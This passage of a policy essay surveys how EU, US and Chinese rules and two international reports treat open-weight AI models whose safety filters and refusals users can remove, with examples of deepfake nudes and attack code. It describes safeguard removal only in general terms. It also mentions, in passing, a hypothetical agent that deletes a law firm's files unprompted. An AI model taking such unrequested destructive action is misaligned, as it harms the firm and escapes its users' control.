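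The regulation is more lenient after release. When people report getting around a safeguard, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it distributes the system, and the explanatory text mentions open-source releases as an example. A company that hosts an image generator could block the workaround the same day. For an open-weight developer, a reasonable response might be to fix the next version and ask sites to take down the worst copies.

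The Act calls people who use these systems deployers, even if they don't offer the system to anyone else. Whether a deployer breaks the ban depends on their purpose. A studio that deletes a filter to make fake nudes of an actress breaks it. An artist who deletes the filter to draw nudes of imaginary people doesn't, nor does a studio whose software produces a forbidden image by accident. But the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out personal, non-professional use, so criminal law probably applies instead to a man who makes a fake nude of his neighbour at home.

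Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two is the maximum. The law firm Cooley points out that systems already on the market get no exemption. But a day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban.

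For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography, but found live fake images of only eight. Many of the other links were pages that paired a politician's name or portrait with a nudification tool, or search results for material that may no longer exist. A page that offers to undress a named politician still shows that her picture is at risk, even if no one has made a fake yet.

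### United States: disclosure laws and proposals to block releases

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it for the time being. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds and prepare to act if the risks grew. President Biden had requested the report in an executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

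States have since passed their own laws, and members of Congress have proposed stronger ones. The table is based on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main demands on large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
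| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal in Congress | Undergo evaluations, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal in Congress | Get approval before releasing an advanced model |
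| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Accept government evaluators inside the company and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

The state laws mostly require developers to be transparent about safety, not to use particular safeguards. A developer could publish a safety framework that relies on a bundled filter, and critics could then point out that users can delete the filter. Illinois's auditors may eventually raise the same objection. After the weights are released, the main remaining duty is to report incidents, which an open-weight developer will often learn about from the news.

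All three federal proposals would let the government block dangerous models. For an open-weight model, that power is useful only before the weights are published. The MONITOR Act would therefore affect open-weight releases most, and its effect would depend largely on whether officials tested the model with its safeguards on or off.

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule may not cover many models with their guardrails removed. When a criminal removes a model's refusals and uses it to break into a clinic's computers, the model does what he intended. The rule seems better suited to an agent that deletes a law firm's files without being told to.

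On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees issued a report on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They consider this a security risk that would take years to undo. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairmen want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to strengthen American open models.

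Their proposal restricts the companies that use a model but places no requirements on its developer. If the law firm worked on a federal contract, it might have to replace a Qwen model, even one it ran offline behind a good filter. The proposal wouldn't affect an attacker who had a copy of GLM-5.3 with its guardrails removed.

### China: rules for services and guidance for developers

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the measures as focused on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less attention to the dangers specific to advanced models. Such duties suit a wrapper guardrail well, because the company that runs a chatbot can filter its answers, but they are much harder to apply to someone who runs the weights privately.

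The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework began in 2024 as guidance rather than law and reached version 3.0 in September 2026. Its first version warned that security flaws in a foundation model can carry over into the models people build on it. An easily removed safeguard can be such a flaw, since everyone who builds on the model inherits it. Z.ai and Concordia AI's framework, which sets out three release zones, deals more directly with whether to publish a model, but developers follow it voluntarily.

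### What two international reports say about removable safeguards

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) makes no policy recommendations. It describes open-weight models as valuable for research and for people with few resources, but notes that their safeguards are easier to remove, that nobody can recall the models, and that people can use them where no one is monitoring. It also describes most risk management as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started to turn some practices into law.

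The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets research priorities. It ranks training-data filtering as the safeguard currently hardest to remove after release, and calls for worst-case tests that include deliberate retraining for harm. For sexual images, it calls for safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and describes standards and adoption as a bigger obstacle than the science. The new edition also gives more prominence to societal resilience, meaning preparation for misuse that is not prevented.

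Neither report treats a wrapper as a way to make dangerous weights safe to publish. People who accept the same evidence disagree about what governments should do instead, and the reports don't settle that question.

### Four approaches to release

Some people want developers to withhold the weights of models above a threshold of danger. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an article in Transformer, argues for stricter conditions as models become more capable, and suggests that some weights might in future go only to verified users. The best argument for withholding weights is that publication can't be undone. But a voluntary limit is weak because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

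The main objection is that a law can't stop developers outside its reach from releasing similar models. If the EU had stopped a European company from publishing a model like GLM-5.3, attackers could still have downloaded Z.ai's. Defenders would have lost a European alternative, and some would have turned to the Chinese model that the House chairmen worry about. A threshold works best for the first model to reach a dangerous ability and less well for later ones. Under this approach, filters play no part in deciding whether to release a model, but they reduce the loss from withholding it, because the developer can still offer it as a filtered service.

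Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in stages through tiers of access, with wider release only after credible evidence that the risks are manageable. This avoids a permanent ban based on a guess about what the model might do. It also uses wrappers when they are most useful, before publication, because a hosted filter can block harmful requests and the host can see from its logs what people are trying to do.

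But those logs can be misleading because they only cover the filtered service. If the filter stops 500 requests for attack code in a month and no attacks follow, the developer has learned that the service is fairly safe with the filter, but not what the people who sent those requests would do with the weights. Before the last stage, the developer needs test results for the model without the filter, and enough time to act on them.

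Governments could leave developers free to publish models and put duties on the companies that offer them to others. Wrappers matter most under this approach, because a law could require the clinic or an image service to keep a filter on. Shultz and colleagues would also give duties to app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars. If a payment provider dropped a nudification site, the site couldn't get around that by deleting a filter.

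The EU's strictest platform duties apply only to the largest services, but most fake sexual images are on small sites, often outside the EU. British and American rules now require sites to remove such images within 48 hours, while the EU has no fixed deadline. Rules for companies also don't reach a man who runs an image model at home and keeps the pictures to himself.

**Keeping release free and strengthening defences** is close to what the US agency recommended in 2024. Open models help researchers, small companies and security teams, and a restriction hinders all of them to some degree even if the feared attack never happens. Defenders can also put safeguards where the person running the model can't delete them. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, whichever model the customer used. The Singapore Consensus supports such screening, although it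 also calls for worst-case tests before release.

Wrappers would remain voluntary under this approach, as a protection against mistakes and hidden instructions.

How well this works depends on the harm. Once the clinic learns of a flaw in its appointment system, it can fix it, and the attacker can no longer use the model to exploit that flaw. A site can delete a fake nude within 48 hours, but by then the colleagues of the woman it depicts may have seen it, and she can't undo that.
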